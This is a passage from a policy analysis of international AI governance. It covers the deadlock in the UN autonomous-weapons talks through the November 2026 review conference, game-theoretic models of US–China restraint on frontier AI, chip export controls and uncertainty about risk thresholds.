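Incident reports need shared definitions. If one country reports near misses and another reports only actual harm, nobody can compare their figures or tell whether a type of accident is becoming more common. California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident for this reason. At the Shanghai conference, Graylin heard a proposal for common international categories, reporting forms and thresholds for urgent cases, under which countries would also recognise the results of one another's tests. Its model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement,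 in which the American and Soviet navies adopted signals and rules to avoid collisions while remaining adversaries. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 will be of little use if they disagree about what an incident is.

With dangerous models, however, the most permissive country can undo everyone else's limits. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people anywhere can download and modify them. A ban on releasing models that help amateurs make biological weapons would therefore fail if another framework allowed such releases. Limits on training have a similar weakness, since developers can use computers abroad. Graylin reports that Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on advanced foreign chips, through partners outside China. A limit that covered only data centres in China would miss much of this training.

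Such limits need the same rules for every country with developers capable of building these models, and a common method of checking compliance. If two groups of countries kept separate registers of advanced chips with different definitions, a chip resold from one group to the other might appear in both registers or in neither. The United States and China could write the rules between themselves, without creating a world AI organisation, and leave other matters to the existing frameworks. But they would need the cooperation of any third country where their companies rented enough computing power to train a frontier model.

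## Deadlock

When a danger requires the same rules everywhere, one government's refusal can leave all the others without those rules. The talks on autonomous weapons are deadlocked in this way, although most parties now want a treaty.

### Deadlock and other failures to agree

In a deadlock, at least one party whose consent is needed prefers no agreement to any text on offer. According to the University of Cambridge, *Deadlocks in Multilateral Negotiations* (Narlikar, 2010), a collection of studies by political scientists, argues that politicians often propose solutions before they have found the cause. The book considers six explanations, including a party having an alternative it prefers to the deal, bluffing, the institution's decision rules and domestic politics. The cause matters because a better offer may win over a government that has a good alternative, but would only reward one that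 is bluffing.

In a delay, by contrast, there is a text that every necessary party would accept, but the parties haven't yet found it or finished the formalities. More time can end a delay, but ending a deadlock requires a change in what the parties want or can offer each other.

Sometimes governments never begin negotiating a treaty. They discussed a forest treaty before the 1992 Earth Summit and failed to agree on one, but they have never seriously negotiated a treaty on coral reefs. Binding limits on frontier AI are so far closer to the coral reef case. *International Nonregimes* (Dimitrov, Sprinz, DiGiusto and colleagues, 2007) argues that scholars should study issues without a treaty, because research on successful agreements alone cannot show what prevents agreement.

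Failure can also suit some participants. Researchers who reviewed more than 1,000 papers on negotiation, writing for the Association of MBAs, distinguish between impasses that all sides want, impasses that one side forces on the others, and impasses that nobody wants. A deadlock is usually forced. The government responsible may still value the meetings, because they let it appear willing to negotiate and keep the subject in a forum where that government has a veto.

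### Why a government blocks a text

A government judges each text against its no-agreement alternative, meaning what it expects to get if the talks fail. Suppose a military power and a state that wants a treaty value the possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Value to the military power | Value to the treaty supporter |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 5 | 2 |
| Voluntary guidelines | 6 | 1 |
| Binding ban | 2 | 8 |

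The military power blocks the ban, which would leave it 3 points worse off than no agreement. The treaty supporter blocks the guidelines because it thinks they would relieve the pressure for a ban. Yet the ban has the highest combined value, so the two could still agree on it if the supporter offered something worth between 3 and 6 points in return. The Montreal Protocol's fund provided this kind of compensation to developing countries. But Austria or Mexico has little to offer the United States or Russia in exchange for giving up a weapon. Only another military power could offer the most relevant concession, giving up the same weapon.

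A government may block a weapons protocol that it could simply refuse to join, because a ban among other states can still affect it. The ban could bind allies whose forces fight alongside its own, discourage companies from supplying parts, and make its use of the weapon look illegitimate. The military power in the example would therefore prefer no ban at all to one that bound only other states.

### What the consensus rule adds

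Under the consensus rule, one such government can block an agreement. Suppose each of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text. The chance that nobody objected would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent. A treaty needs consensus at least twice, once to open negotiations and once to adopt the result, so the chance of passing both would be about 8 per cent.

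Governments consult one another and often act in groups, so their objections are not independent. If all 128 always objected together or not at all, the same 1 per cent risk would let a text pass 99 per cent of the time. If one state was certain to object and the other 127 never did, no text would ever pass, even though the average risk would be below 1 per cent. The weapons talks are closer to the second case, since a few governments make nearly all the serious objections.

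The formula also assumes that the text is fixed, but drafters can weaken a text until nobody objects. The consensus rule applies to procedure too, so a government can use up time by objecting to an agenda or a speaker without having to defend its position on weapons.

### The talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

When experts first met in Geneva in May 2014, only Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Vatican supported a ban on autonomous weapons, according to The Verge's *Only five countries actually want to ban killer robots*. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law (the law on conduct in war) applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use.

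Campaigners hoped the 2021 review conference would produce a mandate to negotiate, but Stop Killer Robots reported that the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", with ten days of meetings in 2022. A campaign statement published by UNA-UK accused a minority of states, including the United States and Russia, of using the consensus rule to hold the majority hostage. The expert group's 2022 report contained no prohibitions or regulations, and Stop Killer Robots told the parties that the convention was deadlocked.

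In 2023, the parties gave the group the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from session to session. In September 2025, Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention among them, just over half of all parties.

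The United States supported the General Assembly's first two resolutions on autonomous weapons but voted against the third in 2025, according to Electe's *The Treaty That Explains Everything*, a company newsletter. In the expert group, some states refused to confirm the rules of procedure or blocked observers, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, which also noted that it seemed difficult to find anyone willing to chair the 2026 review conference.

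The group adopted its final report in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called it significantly watered down. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, the group defined autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, and excluded cases where a person chooses the specific target and the timing. It advised states to keep the weapons under responsible human command, to limit where, for how long and against what they operate, and to be able to switch them off where feasible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, objected that the group had only restated general principles. It wanted bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons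 and on those that target people.

Before the review conference, the main governments stood roughly as follows.

- **The United States** wanted a non-binding text. In a working paper it argued that states could revise such a text as technology changed and apply it at once, without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.
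- **Russia** preferred open-ended discussions, and at most voluntary guidelines.
- **China** has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. But it defines these narrowly, as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started, so a ban on its terms would cover few systems.
- **India** voted against the first General Assembly resolution in 2023, and has preferred to keep the subject in Geneva, where decisions need its consent.
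- **The states wanting a treaty** included most of Latin America and much of Europe. On 22 October, 50 countries, among them France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, though the United Kingdom did not join them, as Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) summarised from the Guardian.

A week later, a General Assembly committee called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

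### The review conference of November 2026

The most ambitious proposal came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. It called for an expert group to negotiate in three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft protocol that year. The proposal named no specific prohibitions and would have built on the elements the expert group had already agreed on (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower plan (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

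| Proposal or decision | What it would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Decision of the conference | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

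The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). One issue was when the European Union, an observer, could speak. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and failed to carry out the formal review of the convention for which they had met.

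Talks on the mandate continued behind closed doors, and Løvold gives the fullest account of them. (He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.) Schialer's plan had majority support early in the week, but by Thursday evening the drafters had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon a new text proposed a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. The treaty's supporters then gave way in stages:

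1. They replaced the protocol with an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol".
2. They dropped the presumption.
3. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday they considered a text that left the instrument's legal force open, but would still have had states "negotiate" it and include "prohibitions and restrictions".
4. By 3.30 a.m., after further Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

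The final bargaining ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Under the resulting decision, the expert group will write an instrument by consensus and report in 2028. Its report must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The first session begins on 1 March 2027.

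### Achievement or postponement

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes both.

Nakamitsu's view has some support. The previous mandate was only for elements of an instrument, whereas the new one is for the instrument itself and sets a date for deciding its legal form. The conference president, Julien Thöni, expects the work to separate weapons that existing law forbids from those that states can regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). But the new mandate uses the same verb, "elaborate", that the parties chose in 2021, and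 the recommendation on legal form will need consensus, so Russia and the United States will each be able to block it.

The parties agreed on the decision, but it sets out the next diplomatic steps and does not require any army to change its weapons, so the negotiation remains deadlocked on binding rules. The parties also have a weak, voluntary consensus on the September elements, which the conference formally endorsed and which mostly explain how to follow existing law. Two of the four outcomes, deadlock and weak consensus, are therefore present in the same forum.

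Russia kept refusing as the majority made concessions, which is good but not conclusive evidence of a deadlock. Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions allowing any negotiation. The claim may have been a tactic, or Moscow may not have reconsidered its position that week. Russia also accepted the final mandate, so it did not prefer a complete end to the talks.

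The American position leaves more room for agreement, although not on a treaty. The United States offered to complete voluntary guidelines, so the treaty's supporters could probably end the deadlock by accepting those, if Russia also agreed. The supporters have a veto too. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots urged states to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol, but none of the supporters blocked the final text. They presumably preferred two more years of talks to letting the expert group's mandate lapse.

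### Leaving a blocked forum

Stop Killer Robots noted that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had called on states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. States missed that deadline, and Løvold argues that governments serious about regulating these weapons will have to do so outside the convention. They could use the General Assembly, where a majority can open negotiations and adopt a treaty, or meet on their own.

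The 163 votes in October suggest that the General Assembly could easily find a majority. But that resolution called on the convention's parties to negotiate "an instrument", which need not be binding, in Geneva. Some governments may have voted for it without wanting a treaty elsewhere. Løvold estimates that 130 countries support a new treaty, which would still be two-thirds of the Assembly.

A majority vote cannot make the military powers join a treaty, as the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 shows. Russia has never signed it. The United States signed but never ratified it, and announced in 2019 that it did not intend to. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020, so a military power that stays out at first can still join later, at least if the treaty's rules place little burden on it.

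The ban on anti-personnel landmines is the precedent for a treaty among willing states. In May 1996, the parties to the weapons convention tightened its rules on mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa the following year to sign a ban. They negotiated outside the UN, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for its mines in Korea, but the other governments refused. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the treaty without the United States. Amnesty International UK has called for a similar process on autonomous weapons.

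The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the treaty banning landmines. Even so, its members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in landmines almost ended. The treaty's weakness became clearer after Russia laid mines extensively in Ukraine. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the Russian threat.

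A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face this difficulty sooner. Much of the landmine ban's benefit came from clearing mines, which a country can do on its own territory whether or not Russia takes part. But giving up autonomous weapons does not make a country any safer from a neighbour that keeps them. Japan's government made a similar argument in 2024, when it called for "effective rules" that included the states with advanced technology and opposed legally binding provisions. A treaty without China, North Korea and Russia would bind Japan but not its most heavily armed neighbours.

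The treaty's supporters would gain clearer rules in return. They could adopt the two bans the ICRC wants without Russian or American consent, and apply them when they buy weapons or export parts. A ban might also make some uses harder to defend in public, though less so for governments that already reject the principle. Leaving the convention would give the United States and Russia less reason to keep negotiating there, so supporters may prefer to prepare an outside process while the expert group works, and decide after the 2028 report whether to use it. A credible plan to leave could also improve their bargaining position in Geneva, because blocking a text there would no longer be enough to prevent a treaty.

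## How rivalry between the United States and China shapes the bargain

The United States and China could agree on limits for frontier AI by themselves, whereas any of 128 governments can block a text in the weapons talks. Yet the two countries' presidents met three times in 2026 without agreeing to restrict what their companies may build. Rivalry, the usual explanation, is not sufficient, because Washington and Moscow were also rivals when they agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals. Whether rivals can agree depends largely on whether a government would gain by breaking an agreement that the other side kept.

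### Three versions of the problem

Suppose each government either restrains its AI developers or lets them race. Restraint by both is worth 4 to each, a race between them is worth 2 to each, and a government that restrains alone gets 0. The kind of problem they face then depends on what a government gets from racing while its rival holds back:

| What the government does | Payoff if the rival restrains | Payoff if the rival races |
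|---|---|---|
| Restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Races, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| Races, in a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better whether the rival restrains itself (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). Both governments therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both restrained themselves. Promises don't help, because a government that is certain its rival will keep its word still gains by breaking its own.

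If racing alone is worth 3, the game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Neither government wants to cheat on a partner it trusts, but restraint is still risky. If a government thinks its rival will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* ≥ 2/3. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint will still race if each is only 60 per cent confident that the other will restrain.

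Good evidence of the other side's intentions could be enough for cooperation in a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires a penalty for cheating.

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma and that the obstacles to cooperation are greater than they were for nuclear weapons, partly because civilian and military AI are hard to separate and new developers can enter the field more easily. Dasdan's main illustration is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on weapons rules. But Russia and Ukraine were already fighting, so either would have immediately lost lives and territory by holding back. The United States and China, by contrast, are at peace and trade heavily with each other.

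The obstacles that Dasdan lists would make an agreement harder to enforce, but they do not show that a country gains more by racing alone than by mutual restraint. That depends on what the winner of a race would get. Someone who expects the first country with superhuman AI to dominate the others will put the payoff from racing alone well above 4. Someone who expects that country to lose control of its AI will put it much lower, perhaps below what each country would get if both raced.

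In a third kind of game, both governments want a common standard but disagree about which one. Say a shared American standard is worth 4 to the United States and 3 to China, a shared Chinese standard is worth the reverse, and separate standards are worth 1 to each. Once they settle on either standard, neither gains by abandoning it, so the agreement needs almost no enforcement. The difficulty is settling on one. If they choose independently, one equilibrium has each insisting on its own standard with probability 3/5. They then fail to match 52 per cent of the time, and each gets 2.2 on average, less than the 3 it would get if both used the other's standard.

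The rival frameworks led by the two countries partly fit this game, because each country wants others to adopt its technology. When the United States and its partners signed the San Francisco Declaration in mid-November 2026, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether it would affect the coming summit. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles, according to the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (2026). Other countries can still use both sides' technology, however, so separate standards may hurt the two powers less than the example assumes, and they are under less pressure to settle.

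### How quickly each side would notice cheating

Governments repeatedly choose between restraint and racing, which can make restraint rational even in a prisoner's dilemma. Each can restrain itself as long as the other does, and race permanently once it sees the other cheat. Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. The factor is low if the government is impatient or thinks the contest may end soon.

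Lasting restraint is worth 4/(1 − δ) to each side. If a government cheats and its rival notices after one round, the cheater gets 5 once and then 2 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that restraint is at least as good when 4 ≥ 5 − 3δ, that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.

If the rival notices only after two rounds, the cheater collects 5 twice. Its total is 5 + 5δ + 2δ²/(1 − δ), and the condition becomes 4 ≥ 5 − 3δ². Now δ must be at least √(1/3), or about 0.58. In general δ has to satisfy δⁿ ≥ 1/3, where *n* is the number of rounds before detection. A larger prize for racing alone raises the requirement further:

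| Rounds before the rival notices | Lowest δ if racing alone pays 5 | Lowest δ if racing alone pays 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Suppose a government sees a 50 per cent chance in each round that somebody will gain a decisive lead, after which its own restraint no longer matters. Its δ can then be at most 0.5. With a payoff of 5 for racing alone, it would keep an agreement if its rival could detect cheating after one round, but not if detection took two. Better verification could therefore make an agreement possible even if neither government's aims had changed.

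Dasdan doubts that repeated interaction can sustain cooperation on AI, because this would require patient players, endless repetition and perfectly observable actions. Actions need not be perfectly observable, since sufficiently patient governments can tolerate some delay in detecting violations. The doubt about patience is harder to answer, because a government that expects AI to settle the balance of power within a few years has little reason to fear punishment after that.

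### Why a long future can delay agreement

If both governments care a lot about the future, they may find an agreement easier to enforce but harder to negotiate. The political scientist James Fearon (1998) showed why in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. A state that cheats has more to lose when the future matters more to it, but states also bargain harder over the terms because they will have to live with them for longer.

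In the standards game, suppose China can either accept the American standard now, for 3 a round, or hold out for one round in the hope that Washington will give in. If it holds out, China gets 1 instead of 3 in that round, so it loses 2. If Washington then gives in, China gains 1 in every later round, which is worth δ/(1 − δ) today. With a discount factor δ of 0.5, that gain is worth only 1, so China should accept at once. With δ at 0.9, it is worth 9, and holding out is worthwhile if China sees more than about a 22 per cent chance that Washington will yield. The same is true for Washington, so two patient governments may both hold out.

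The United States and China both have some reason to think that waiting favours them. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interpreted Xi's diplomacy in May as an attempt to gain more time and strategic space for China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believes China is probably many years behind in chips. If China expects to close the gap and the United States expects to widen it, each will want to put off any agreement that would lock in their present positions.

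Fearon's argument applies best when the parties expect to be able to enforce an agreement, because otherwise they have little reason to fight over its terms. On limits to frontier AI, the United States and China have so far mostly negotiated over whether and how to talk, and have not publicly begun to bargain over terms.

### The talks from Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology controls. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi made matching statements on human control of nuclear weapons.

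Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 led to trade deals and a shared slogan. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) called for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The results on technology were less clear. DigiChina's Stanford forum of specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, described the promise of the new channels for dialogue as uncertain. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more positive, saying the meeting had helped to put AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic talks.

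The visit also came after Michael Kratsios, who advises the White House on science, alleged in a memo that organisations in China were trying to steal US developers' most advanced AI on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that by September, fears of catastrophic risk had moved AI to the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting. China's commerce ministry said the AI talks at that month's trade consultations were the first held in that setting, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent pressed for an incident channel at the pre-summit meetings.

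At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The two governments then published almost identical sentences about the new dialogue and incident channel, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In the American version, a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" would hold its next exchange "by" November, while in the Chinese version, an "AI Dialogue" would hold it "in" November.

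"Super intelligence" is misleading here because researchers normally use the term for systems far more capable than people, while Trump prefers it as a name for AI in general. Berkowitz reported that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses only "AI". The two countries agreed to discuss the subject even though they could not settle on a common name for it.

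Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability depend less on the two presidents.

### What the incident channel can do

An incident channel is most useful when one government might mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose criminals used a Chinese model to break into American hospitals. A quick message from Beijing could help Washington rule out a state operation, if American officials believed it. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent similarly described the aim of the wider dialogue as preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange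 methods of testing advanced models before release.

The channel still lacked important details when the presidents met again. After the September summit, Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

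Even with clear rules, governments would have a reason to stay silent. Reporting that a laboratory had lost control of a model would reveal a weakness, and perhaps a capability the other side did not know about. The channel will probably work better for incidents the other government is likely to discover anyway.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

In October the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Afterwards the two governments gave noticeably different accounts:

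| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue on "SI" and a channel for SI incidents | Dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions; joint guardrails | Xi's call for coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control |

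The American claim about military decisions comes from an interview Bessent gave to CNBC the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent first said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

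If a general orders an offensive and autonomous drones then choose their own targets, the operation satisfies the narrow version of the rule but breaks the broad one. The narrow version would require little of either country, since neither is known to want software to start major operations by itself. The broad version would be a deep commitment, and it is hard to reconcile with the position of the United States, which opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons at the Geneva conference that same week.

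The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention AI in military decisions. It presents human control of AI as something Xi called for, but describes an action plan for the overall relationship as agreed by both sides. Beijing may have accepted the military point privately without publishing it, or Bessent may have turned a general exchange into a specific agreement. Over a week later, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

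Trump's own statements are also hard to reconcile. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day he told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to develop joint guardrails, the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the presidents discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Trump may be willing to accept a few rules with China while rejecting global ones, but he has not said what the rules with China would be.

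Bessent had expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the new AI dialogue, whose next session was due in November. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December. They said more about trade. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that China's commerce ministry had announced the first meeting of the new Board of Trade, held by video on 13 November, and plans for a working group on agriculture.

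### Chip controls in the bargain

On Monday 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions extend to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, which is how many of them train their frontier models. They took effect on the day of the meeting, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

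Chip controls make an agreement less attractive to the United States, because they slow China without restraining American companies. They also make mutual restraint less attractive to China. If both countries stopped where they are now, China would remain behind, and the controls would make it harder to catch up later. Suppose this reduced the value of mutual restraint for China from 4 to 2.5, while racing alone was still worth 3. China would then gain by cheating, and the game would change for it from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma.

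The United States could also offer to relax its export controls in exchange for real limits on Chinese developers. This might appeal to Beijing, since CSIS counted heading off new controls among its aims in May. But it is hard to find a concession that China would value and the United States could tolerate. Bessent said that the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, Nvidia's H200, had attracted few orders because Chinese companies were trying to build their own. Permission to buy more H200s would therefore be a weak offer. Access to better chips would be a stronger one, but it would help China in an AI race if the agreement failed.

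The new restrictions did not stop the summit, and the warm tone in Shenzhen suggests both presidents were willing to separate the chip dispute from the rest of the relationship. That may be easier while the AI talks require so little of either side.

### Which game the evidence fits

Which of the three games applies, if any, depends on the subject. Human control over nuclear launches fits none of them, because each government prefers to keep that control whatever the other does. Incident warnings are closest to a stag hunt, since both sides want to avoid a false alarm but need some confidence that the other will report honestly. Technical standards fit the third game reasonably well.

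On frontier development, American officials mostly talk as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. Bessent argues that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. A government that sees its lead as its protection will want to keep it whether or not the other side holds back.

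Xi's calls for human control sound more like a stag hunt, but they are weak evidence of one. In the stag hunt above, a government that had already decided to race would still raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by persuading its rival to hold back. It would therefore make the same appeals as a sincere government. A country that is behind also has more to gain from slowing the leader.

Xi's sincerity may not matter much, because one government with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma is enough to produce a race. If the United States gets 5 by racing while China restrains itself, it will race whatever China does. China then gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining itself, so it will race too, even if it would have kept an agreement. To hold back, American leaders would have to fear quick detection and a damaging response, or come to believe that winning was worth less than they had thought; reassurance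 about China's intentions would not be enough.

Some researchers reject the idea that the two countries are racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese dash for superintelligence, and that talk of a race could help to create one. Much of Chinese policy emphasizes spreading AI through the economy, which has no end point at which one country wins. Arguably, the United States is not racing either, because private companies do most of the development there and compete largely with one another. If this view is right, both governments would give up less through mutual restraint than they assume, and the stag hunt would be the better model. But they could still end up racing, because each would hold back only if it were at least two-thirds confident that the other was not racing.

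This view is more convincing about the governments' motives than about the effects of their actions. American and Chinese companies keep building more capable models whether or not anyone has ordered them to beat the other country. The November chip rules also show that Washington is acting to preserve a lead, whatever Beijing intends.

Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also had to settle tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. A definition of a serious AI incident would make the channel more useful, but it would require so little sacrifice that agreeing to it could not show which game the two governments are playing. Better evidence would be a step that requires a large sacrifice from the government taking it and is visible to the other, such as a binding limit on its own developers before the rival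 has adopted one.

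## Technical complexity and scientific uncertainty

Two governments that wanted to restrain their AI developers would still have to define which systems the rules cover, agree on how dangerous those systems are, verify each other's compliance, and keep the rules up to date. Technical complexity can interfere with each step. Unclear definitions mostly lead to vague or fragmented rules. Disputes about risk tend to end in promises to study the problem, and weak verification makes governments unwilling to accept strict limits. Fast technical change favours soft law, which governments can revise quickly.

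### Defining what the rules cover

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls AI a "moving target" because the term has meant programs built on logical rules, then systems that learn from data, and now also agents that act independently. The panel's definition covers machine systems that perceive, learn and act. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that this wording leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that official definitions have drifted in this direction since 2019. A treaty that copied such a definition would still have to specify whether its duties fell on the developer, the company that deploys a system or the person who uses it.

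When governments answer such questions separately, they get frameworks that don't match. But disagreement over definitions is a poor explanation for deadlock, because governments that argue over a definition often disagree about what to forbid. The expert group on autonomous weapons agreed on a description of these weapons in September 2026, and two months later Russia still refused to negotiate. China's narrow definition of the weapons it would ban is partly a bargaining position.

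### Known and unknown thresholds

Countries may cooperate better against a danger if they know where it begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with a game in which groups of ten students could pay to prevent a disaster that would cost them all money. Some groups knew the threshold, meaning the total they had to contribute, while others knew only a range. The experiment also varied whether players knew the size of the loss. Groups that knew the threshold usually cooperated, even if they were unsure about the size of the loss, but cooperation collapsed when players knew only a range for the threshold.

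The same researchers varied the width of the range in a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) describes its set-up and results. Each of the ten players had €20 in savings and €11 to spend on up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip paid each player 5 cents. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, everyone lost €15. Players could announce how much they meant to contribute, but their announcements were not binding.

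If the threshold is known to be 150, the players can reach it by each buying 15 chips for €6. A player who leaves out one €1 chip brings the total down to 149 and loses €15, so nobody who trusts the others gains by cheating, and the game is a stag hunt. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. With the 5-cent payment, the buyer gets back only 20 cents from a €1 chip that is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

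| Threshold | What one more chip within the range is worth to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05, if it is the chip that reaches the threshold | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | About €1.55 | 40% |
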